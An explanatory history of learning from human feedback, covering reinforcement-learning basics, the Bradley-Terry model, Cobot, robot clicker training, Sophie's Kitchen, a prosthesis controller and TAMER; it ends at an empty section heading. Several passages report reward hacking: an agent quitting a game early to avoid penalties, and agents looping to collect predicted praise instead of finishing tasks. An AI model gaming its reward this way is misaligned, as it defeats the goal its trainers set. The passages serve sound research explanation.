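# The early history of learning from human feedback: from trained game agents and robots to language models

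## What is learning from human feedback, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a machine on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a score written by a programmer. In the most common form today, developers collect judgments, fit a model that predicts them, and then train a second model to behave in ways that the first scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude rely on it. Researchers worked on learning from human feedback for most of two decades, mainly with game-playing programs and robots, before anyone applied it to a large language model.

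In June 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind presented a simulated one-legged robot that had learned to do a backflip from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe how a person watched pairs of short clips of the robot moving and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 such choices, the robot could flip, land upright and go again. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the team also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, which worked but produced a much less elegant result. The paper's statement that it is "unclear" how anyone would write such a formula is therefore a little too strong, but the formula took longer to produce than the hour spent choosing clips, and it captured less of what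 people mean by a good backflip.

### Reinforcement learning and the part it takes for granted

Learning from human feedback developed within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, then receives a single number, the reward, along with a new observation. In one of the book's examples, an office robot collects empty drink cans. It observes its battery level and chooses whether to search, wait, or go back and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

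A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in a run, and a segment is a short clip from a trajectory. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. For the can-collecting robot, the policy could be a table with two rows. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

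What counts is reward over the long run. Later rewards usually weigh less than earlier ones, and the quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If γ is 0.99, the same rewards add up to 100, because later rewards count for more. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. A situation may bring no reward and still have a high value, like a chess position one move from checkmate. The difference between reward and value causes problems when people give the rewards, because someone who praises an agent may be praising the step it just took or the situation that step leads to.

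Sutton and Barto give the formal version in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a discount rate, and a reward function R that gives a number to each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. (An observation may show only part of the state.)

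R differs from the other items on that list because it records what somebody wants. The chapter warns that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. In chess, at least, the rules determine who has won. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) considers highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, keeping away from the kerb and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things. A reward function would need an exact weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could state those weights. They wrote MDP\R for a Markov decision process without its reward function. Human feedback was meant for this situation, where the robot or simulator and the learning algorithm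 are available but the goal exists only in somebody's mind.

### Ways of conveying a goal

A programmer can simply write R. This demands that the programmer translate a wish into quantities the machine can measure, and the backflip formula that OpenAI published gives an idea of the work. In words, it is:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The formula has no term for landing upright. Numbers like 0.3 and 0.05 tend to come from trial and error, and Abbeel and Ng report that engineers commonly adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. When the formula rewards something other than what the engineers want, the agent learns to do what the formula rewards. This is called reward hacking. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention an agent that learned to leave a game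 early because doing so avoided negative rewards.

A person who demonstrates a task doesn't have to write a formula for the reward, but does have to perform the task. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of inferring a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Their central difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including the useless one that is zero everywhere. Demonstrations can also be hard to provide, since few people can show how to move a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner trained on demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

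Giving feedback on the machine's own behaviour demands less of a person, who only has to recognise good work. In one form, evaluative feedback, the person gives a number or presses a "good" or "bad" button for what the agent has just done. The difficulty is keeping these ratings consistent, so that a 7 still means the same thing after the agent has improved and the trainer's standards have risen with it. In a comparison, the person doesn't use a scale and only says which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots.

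However, one choice between two clips conveys only about one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or far better. People can also correct an action, advise on the next one, or explain in ordinary language what went wrong, and Kaufmann and colleagues count all of these as human feedback. Scores and comparisons matter most in the early history.

### Why a person cannot be the reward signal

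A person can supply the rewards in place of the environment, and some of the earliest agents of this kind learned directly from rewards that people gave. Doing this for deep networks would take too much of the trainer's time. Christiano and colleagues describe systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A trainer who watched a thousand hours of play at forty hours a week would need about six months for one training run, and would have to react to every step. A simulator that can run much faster than real time would have to slow down to the trainer's pace. If the run failed, or someone wanted to change a setting, the trainer would have to start over.

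The solution is a reward model, a learned function that predicts the human judgment. People judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) fits the reward model to those judgments. The reward model then supplies a number for every step the agent takes, including the great majority that nobody has watched, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses that number like any other reward. In the backflip case, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the person spent less than an hour judging it. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report that a person had to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. They describe the system as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

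Because of this separation, the agent trains on an estimate of human judgement, which is most reliable for behaviour similar to what people have already judged. As training changes the policy, the agent behaves in new ways, and the reward model may give a high score to something no person would approve of. Reward hacking can therefore recur, with the agent exploiting a learned reward function instead of a hand-written one.

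### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs numbers and a comparison supplies none, so something has to convert the one into the other. Nearly all the later work uses a piece of statistics much older than the field. It supposes that each item A has a hidden score s(A), and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

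P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies.

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, point out that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1928 for ranking chess players, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. Bradley was also interested in taste testing, and gave a talk on statistics for it at Cornell in September 1952, *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*. Chess still uses a close relative of the model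 in its Elo ratings. In the common form of the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available game points. Apart from the treatment of draws, this form differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in its units, with one unit of s corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

The model is fitted by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices people made. Suppose the current scores give A a 73% chance against B. If the person chose A, that comparison adds 0.31 to the sum. If the person chose B, it adds 1.31, and moving the two scores closer together would reduce that amount. Many comparisons together recover some of what a single choice leaves out, because the scores end up far apart where people nearly always agree and close together where they split. In a reward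 model, a neural network computes the score from the behaviour itself, so it can also score behaviour that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues took the score of a clip to be the sum of the predicted rewards within it.

The convenience depends on an assumption about people's preferences. Hamilton and colleagues show that the model follows from requiring odds to multiply, so if people prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one. This lets researchers use a modest number of comparisons to estimate preferences between pairs that nobody has judged. It also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, although people's preferences may form such cycles. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) raise two further doubts in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Preferences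 drift over time, while reinforcement learning treats reward as a stable function, and a single function has to represent many people who want different things. Neither doubt matters much for a backflip, but both matter more when the behaviour is an answer to a question about politics or medicine.

### A timeline, 2000 to 2022

OpenAI released GPT, the first in its series of language models trained to predict text, in 2018. "Before the GPT era" therefore means before 2018 and covers the work up to and including the backflip. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the earlier part of the sequence below, and Lambert and colleagues trace the part about language models. The name RLHF came later, in papers from 2021 and 2022, so Christiano and colleagues did not use it.

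- 2000: Ng and Russell publish their algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning.
- 2001: Isbell and colleagues describe an agent that learns from rewards its users give it.
- 2009: Knox and Stone introduce TAMER, which fits a model to a human trainer's feedback.
- 2011: Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduce preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces numerical rewards with comparisons and rankings.
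- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train deep networks from human comparisons on Atari games and simulated robots.
- 2018: OpenAI releases GPT.
- 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tune language models with a reward model fitted to people's choices among four candidate texts.
- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, train language models to write summaries that people prefer.
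- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues extend the method to general question answering, and in November OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

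## How were agents first trained by people's rewards and punishments?

Between 2000 and 2011, researchers trained a chat-room program, robot and animated dogs, a simulated cook and an artificial arm by feeding people's rewards directly into standard learning algorithms, or by similar methods. None of these systems had a reward model to fill in when the trainer was absent, so they depended heavily on how people chose to give feedback, and much of what the researchers learned was about the people doing the training.

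### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users type to move between the rooms of a mansion, talk to others in the same room, and act out gestures with commands known as verbs, such as "comfort" or "hug". From September 1999, a program called Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually among five to twenty people. At first it spoke only when addressed, mostly to give statistics on who interacted with whom. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues then tried to make it act unprompted, as they describe in *Cobot* (2001). They couldn't write rules for when a joke or a change of subject would be welcome, so they let the users train it through reinforcement learning. Earlier uses of this method in conversation, such as spoken dialogue systems, had dealt with one person at a time.

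The learning version appeared on 10 May 2000 and chose among nine actions. Cobot could stay silent, propose sports as a topic, propose politics, quote a sentence from the *Boston Globe*'s sports pages, quote one from its politics pages, comment on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet"), or introduce two users it had not yet seen interact. The other two actions started a roll call, a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces, for instance, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot based its roll calls on a noun or a verb phrase that someone had recently used. It acted only every few minutes because LambdaMOO's users had little patience with talkative programs.

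Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, which gave Cobot a positive or negative number. Users already had playful ways of showing approval, and had been using them on Cobot before it could learn from them. Isbell's team therefore counted verbs such as "hug" as weak rewards and verbs such as "spank" as weak punishments. Cobot credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to its most recent one, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. This rule sometimes credited the wrong action. Cobot still answered people who spoke to it, and someone who rewarded a good answer was unknowingly rewarding the last roll call or headline instead.

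The main design decision was to learn a separate value function and policy for each user. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account of the project, puts the number of training examples at under 700 a month. A single learner would have needed far more to discover which users' presence mattered, because about 250 users might be present or absent in any combination. Separate policies also stopped the most enthusiastic trainers from deciding how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

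Each user's policy was a table of weights, with a row for each feature of the situation and a column for each action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present, and a negative weight made it less likely. The features included how busy the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were in the room, and whether there had just been a roll call. One feature was always on, so its weights recorded what the user liked regardless of the situation. All weights started at zero, so the nine actions were equally likely at first. Cobot chose an action by mixing the policies of the users who were present.

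Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally count as failure in reinforcement learning, but Isbell and colleagues argue that this standard was wrong. Total feedback, rewards and punishments combined, also fell, so users had not just switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it. One explanation is that tastes changed. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that amused them in May could irritate them by September, although the researchers based this on their own experience of LambdaMOO and found it hard to measure. The other explanation is that people stopped giving feedback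 once Cobot was doing what they wanted. User M and another keen trainer, "User S", both gave feedback less often as the months passed, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. An algorithm that counts silence as zero reward cannot detect that a trainer is satisfied. But boredom could have caused the same decline, and it is difficult to distinguish from satisfaction in the records of what users typed.

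The researchers checked whether Cobot's behaviour matched what its trainers had rewarded. User M loved roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 if every action had been equally likely. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M entered the Living Room and became more evenly mixed again when User M left. The policy for User S gave social commentary a probability of 0.38, compared with the equal-chance 0.11. A few users' policies also depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls more when Cobot kept repeating them, and User P, who followed Cobot to its own room and trained it there, seemed to want different things from it in private.

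For most users, though, the learned policy stayed close to giving each action an equal chance, because they had given too little feedback to reveal a preference. The agreement between rewards and behaviour is good evidence that the algorithm worked for the few users who gave it a lot of feedback. It doesn't show whether the community enjoyed the trained Cobot more than an untrained one, and nobody could repeat the same five months on LambdaMOO without the training to compare. Isbell and colleagues report that Cobot became perhaps the most popular resident of the Living Room, but its popularity began with its statistics service, before any reinforcement learning, and some users complained about the extra noise.

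### Clicker training for robot dogs

Cobot's users could only judge what it happened to do, which was adequate because it had only nine actions. A robot with many behaviours may never perform the wanted one while its owner is watching. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer encountered this problem with AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot pet. Their patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, describes a prototype that performed behaviours at random while the trainer waited for it to sit and then said "sit". This took too long when there were many behaviours to name.

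Their solution came from professional animal trainers. In clicker training, the trainer first sounds a clicker and then gives the animal a treat, repeating this some 20 to 50 times until the animal associates the two. The click can then mark a step in the right direction at the moment it happens. To teach a dog to spin, the trainer clicks at any slight turn of the head, then only when the body begins to turn as well, and gives the treat when the dog completes the circle. The trainer adds the command word only after the dog can do the whole movement.

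For AIBO, the word "good" served as the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" served as the treat. When the robot heard "good", it tried behaviours close to the one it had just performed. The patent gives two definitions of "close". One describes each behaviour by characteristics such as its starting position, the body part involved and its purpose, so that similar behaviours lie near each other in a space. The other is a graph of how likely the robot is to move from each behaviour to each of the others. When the robot heard "Bravo", it stored the behaviour, or the whole sequence leading up to it, together with the command the trainer said next.

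Unlike feedback in Cobot, which added to a running estimate of how valuable an action was, "good" guided the robot's next step in the search, and only "Bravo" meant that it had found what the trainer wanted. In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) call the approach promising for teaching unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. They support this by describing their implementation, but they don't measure how fast or how reliably the robot learned, so their work can't be compared with other methods.

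A group at the MIT Media Lab was applying the same idea to animated animals. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, built clicker training into their software for simulated creatures. Bruce Blumberg and others followed with a trainable animated dog in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (2002). These, too, showed that such training could be done, but had no performance measure to compare with Cobot's counts.

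### Sophie's Kitchen

All of this work relied on its designers' assumptions about how people would give feedback. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested those assumptions with a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a player teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. She can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring an automatic reward of −1 and restart the attempt.

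Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each action, which leads to a reward r and a new state s′, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × (highest Q available in s′) − Q(s, a)]

In the formula, 0.3 sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and 0.75 is the discount rate. If all the estimates are still zero and the player gives a reward of 1, the estimate for the action Sophie has just taken rises to 0.3. The formula always applies the reward to an action already taken.

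Eighteen people played the game in the laboratory. They could send Sophie any reward between −1 and 1 at any time by moving the mouse up or down, and were paid $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake she could make alone at the end. The instructions described the rewards as feedback. Players could also click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. Sophie's algorithm did not use the clicks, but they gave the researchers a record of what the rewards were meant for.

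All but one of the players succeeded in teaching Sophie the task, but many did not use rewards as the algorithm assumed. It treated rewards as judgments of the past, so a reward given to an object should have concerned the one Sophie had last used. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards did. As a stricter test, the researchers looked at moments when Sophie was facing the shelf and an empty bowl or tray was on it. Leaving either there was not a step in making a cake, so a positive reward for it could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the eighteen players gave such rewards, and several said in interviews that they had been trying to point Sophie to the next object. Being able to click on objects may itself have encouraged this, so the proportion might differ with other interfaces, but the players were doing it against their instructions.

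This matters because the formula credits the reward to the action Sophie has just taken. Suppose she has just turned to face the shelf, and the player rewards the bowl to mean "pick that up". The algorithm raises its estimated value of turning to the shelf and learns nothing about picking up the bowl.

Players also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also suspected that punishment felt useless to players, since a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it and can seem to be ignoring them. Too much praise can keep an agent from finishing its task. With Sophie's discount rate of 0.75, a reward of 0.5 at every step forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.75), or 2, so an agent that could collect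 it by going back and forth would prefer that to finishing the task for a single reward of 1. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) still lists this among the problems of human reward, warning that a robot praised for poor work may get stuck in a "positive reward circuit".

Players gave more feedback as the session went on, although the researchers, with Cobot in mind, had expected them to give less. The ratio of rewards to actions averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of training. Several players said they realised partway through that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. The setting probably explains much of the difference from Cobot, which received feedback on one action in twenty. Sophie's players had a clear goal, one session and a payment that depended on the result, while Cobot's users were chatting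 with friends and could stop whenever they liked.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then changed Sophie to suit the players. They planned to keep the left mouse button for ordinary feedback and use the right button for guidance, which players could give just before Sophie acted. If a player right-clicked on the bowl, Sophie would try to choose an action that involved the bowl. Guidance affected which action she tried but did not change her estimates of value. In a second user study, Sophie learned significantly better on several measures. In her doctoral thesis, *Socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz (2006) extended the work to follow-up studies with 200 people and found that treating praise and blame differently also made learning more efficient. She planned for Sophie to undo her last action after a negative reward, where an opposite action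 existed, so that players could see their criticism take effect. Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) reported that negative feedback, too, concerned what the agent should do next as well as what it had done.

### An artificial arm

A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that its wearer controls with electrical signals from the remaining muscles. Adjusting one usually takes repeated visits to a clinic, and a wearer who wants a new movement may not be able to specify it through the device's settings. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) proposed that the wearer could instead train the arm by signalling whether it was performing well.

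The researchers recorded muscle signals from the arm of one able-bodied person, who reached out, relaxed and drew the arm back on cue every ten seconds. They made two recordings of about five minutes each, on different days, one for training and one for testing. The learning system received the muscle signals and the current joint angles, and chose speeds for the elbow and wrist of a simulated robotic arm. A trainer watched a screen that showed the arm's actual position with the target position laid over it, and could press keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Otherwise the reward was zero. The system updated itself for every 5 milliseconds of recorded signal, far faster than anyone can press a key, so the researchers let each reward fade out over the following steps. Without this fading, the system didn't settle on an accurate policy.

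The algorithm was an actor-critic method, which has two parts that learn together. The critic estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s, and after each step computes how much better or worse things went than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The actor draws each joint speed at random from a bell curve whose mean μ and spread σ depend on the state. When δ is positive, μ moves towards the speed just tried, and when δ is negative, it moves away. The spread grows when unusual speeds turn out better than expected or ordinary ones turn out worse, and shrinks in the opposite cases, so the system experiments less as it becomes reliable.

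Training took less than ten minutes of the person's time, first with each joint alone and then with both together. The arm then followed the target angles for most of the evaluation period, on both the training recording and a test recording from another day. A hand-written reward gave 1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of the target and −0.5 otherwise. It produced similar tracking after two and a half times as many steps, although the researchers did not design the two experiments to compare training speed. The human-trained arm tended to stop slightly to one side of a target, which Pilarski and colleagues attribute to the trainer's own judgment of what was close enough.

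This was preliminary evidence for prostheses. The arm was simulated, the signals were recorded from one person with two healthy arms, and the trainer could see a target that a programmer had specified. The researchers showed that a few key presses could train a continuous controller in minutes, though a formula would also have worked in this case. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, later examined how different people handle controlling a system and rewarding it at the same time, as a real wearer would have to.

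### People as a source of reward

The arm's formula also shows what goes wrong when a trainer behaves like User M and stops pressing the key once the arm performs well. The reward then falls below the critic's learned prediction, and δ turns negative. Since the arm is mostly making its usual movements, σ grows and the movements become more erratic, until the critic's prediction falls too. Pilarski's team counted this partly as a strength, because the arm would start exploring again if its owner's wishes changed, but they also warned that an inconsistent trainer could spoil a good policy in the same way. A lack of reward may mean that the trainer is satisfied and the agent should keep doing the same thing, or that the trainer's wishes have changed and it should explore.

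In these studies, people gave few rewards when they had other things to do, their rewards changed over time, and individuals differed so much that Cobot needed a policy for each. A trainer could also use the same number to mean "well done", "keep trying" or "pick up the bowl". Adding channels, such as the guidance button, could distinguish some of these meanings, but it doesn't help when the trainer gives no feedback. Trainers who had a separate button for encouragement used the main reward less for that purpose. Pilarski and colleagues wanted a way to keep the reward consistent while the person was less active, and pointed to work by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes their TAMER framework, which learns a model of the trainer's feedback.

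## How did TAMER and its successors model a human trainer?

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) gave the learning agent a reward model, which earlier systems had lacked. Knox and Stone introduced it at the University of Texas at Austin in *TAMER* (2008). The earlier systems Cobot and Sophie passed each human reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm as though the environment had produced it. A TAMER agent instead treats each button press by the trainer as a labelled example of what the trainer thinks of an action. It uses supervised learning to fit the reward model, a function that predicts the trainer's feedback. When the trainer stops pressing buttons, the agent keeps choosing the actions that the function scores highest.

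### The algorithm

TAMER assumes that the trainer's feedback on action a in state s follows some function H(s, a), which exists only in the trainer's head. The agent keeps an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a), and repeats three steps:

1. If the trainer has given feedback h since the last step, compare h with what Ĥ predicted and correct Ĥ.
2. Observe the new state and use Ĥ to predict the feedback for each available action.
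3. Take the action with the highest prediction.

Ĥ can be any model that learns from examples one at a time. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features, which are numbers f₁, f₂ and so on that describe the action in its state. After each piece of feedback, every weight moves in proportion to the error, with α setting the size of the move:

error = h − (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

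They first tried this on Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears each row that fills up. An action was a choice of where the current piece would land. The features recorded how that placement would change 22 measurements of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Suppose all the weights are zero, α is 0.1, and the agent's placement adds one hole. If the trainer gives −1, the error is −1 and the weight on holes becomes −0.1. Other things being equal, the agent now predicts worse feedback for making a hole anywhere, including on boards the trainer has never seen.

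When the trainer gives no feedback, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explain that the trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped because the agent is already doing well. Leaving Ĥ unchanged suits satisfied trainers such as Cobot's User M, because the agent keeps doing what they liked.

In step 3, the agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action, so its discount rate is effectively 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to look further ahead because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer already takes an action's long-run consequences into account. Someone who approves of a Tetris placement has thought about the rows it will help to clear later, so the agent would gain nothing by adding up future approval as well. Ĥ therefore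 serves as a value function, but the agent can learn it by supervised learning, which is much easier. However, the trainer has to understand the task well enough to judge individual actions, and can't simply reward the agent for reaching the goal.

The agent doesn't need to experiment at random either. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing it until it predicts better feedback for another action and tries that instead. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose models that adjust a little with each example and can follow a change in H.

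### Feedback that arrives late

The Tetris agent acted less than once a second, which gave trainers time to react to each placement. In faster tasks, the agent has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone's 2009 paper handles this by assuming that each piece of feedback concerns one recent step, without knowing which. They choose a probability density p(x) for the delay x between an event and the trainer's response to it. Each step's credit is the probability that the feedback was about that step:

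credit = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from the time since the step ended to the time since it began

The credits add up to 1. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds, because people can't react faster than that.

Knox and Stone used the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must drive back and forth between two steep hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. The car took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that the trainer's delay in responding was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as a step ends. That step began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for the trainer to have reacted to it, so its credit is 0. The step before it runs from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the key press. Only 0.10 seconds of that step falls within the 0.4-second range, so its credit is 0.10/0.4, or 0.25.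 The two steps before that lie entirely within the range, so each gets 0.15/0.4, or 0.375.

The agent then sums the features of these steps, weighted by their credit, and applies the usual update to the sum. In 2008, Knox and Stone had suggested a simpler rule in which credit decreases steadily as a step gets older. That rule would have given the most credit to the most recent action, which the trainer had had the least time to see.

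### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew a good deal about artificial intelligence, four had no background in computer science, and none knew what features the agent used. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for agents that learned from the game's score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
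| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER agents learned very quickly, then stopped improving at a level thousands of times below the best programs. Most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think the agent could get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that their update rule was part of the problem. They also thought a weighted sum of these features might be enough to describe an excellent policy but not to predict a person's feedback. TAMER's fast start is a little less unusual than the table suggests, since an earlier version of the relational method cleared about 42 lines in its third game. However, that version lost its skill by the fifth game, while TAMER kept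 what it had learned.

In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER agents trained by nineteen people with two agents that used Sarsa, a standard algorithm similar to Q-learning. The Sarsa agents learned from the task's own reward, which was −1 for every step before the car reached the top. One was tuned for the best total reward over the first 3 attempts and the other over the first 20. Each person trained three TAMER agents for 20 attempts each, and the first agent was for practice. On average, the TAMER agents beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 attempts throughout. They beat the one tuned for 20 attempts for the first five attempts and then about matched it. The best five trainers produced agents that beat both Sarsa agents, while the worst five produced agents that did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least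 as well as the other fifteen.

These results suggest only that people without technical training can train an agent to a decent standard in a few attempts. Needing few attempts is much more useful when each failure damages a robot than when a simulator can run thousands of games overnight.

### Mostly positive reward

Knox and Stone had argued that an agent learning from human feedback didn't need to look ahead, but they later found that looking ahead could ruin its learning. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reexamined records from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game had given more positive reward than negative. Players of Sophie's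 Kitchen had shown the same tendency.

As with Sophie, too much praise can lead an agent that adds up future reward to repeat a loop of behaviour forever, because reaching the goal would end both the attempt and the praise. Knox and Stone had named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. It gets worse as the agent gives more weight to future reward. Praise averaging 0.5 per step totals only 2 at Sophie's discount rate but 50 at a rate of 0.99, which may be more than the agent expects from finishing the task. At a rate of 1, the total is infinite.

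Knox and Stone tested this by giving each of the nineteen Mountain Car trainers' reward models to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward function. With a discount rate of 1, all nineteen models led to the worst performance the task allowed, and with a rate of 0.99, eighteen did. For every trainer's model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at a discount rate of 1 than at 0, where the car usually reached the hilltop. This was reward hacking of a learned reward model, and it happened even though the trainers had used the same feedback to train successful TAMER agents.

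But the nineteen trainers had been working with short-sighted agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, with discount rates from 0 to 1. The robots succeeded less often as the rate rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. At rates of 0.99 and above, most trainers tried to adapt by giving more punishment than reward, but this was rarely enough.

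In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) solved this problem for this small task by returning the robot to the start when it reached the water and letting the attempt continue, so that finishing no longer stopped the rewards. People could then train far-sighted robots about as well as short-sighted ones, and the far-sighted robots learned more. Of 19 successfully trained robots with a discount rate of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten cells off the usual route, and 9 found a way round when Knox and Stone blocked that route. No robot with a rate below 0.9 got round the obstacle. This is good evidence that people's rewards can convey a goal in addition to a list of approved actions.

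The remedy relied on recalculating the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which isn't possible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a method that concentrated on cells near the robot, as most practical algorithms do, far fewer people succeeded. They recommended that applications keep using short-sighted learning for now.

### Feedback as evidence of the right action

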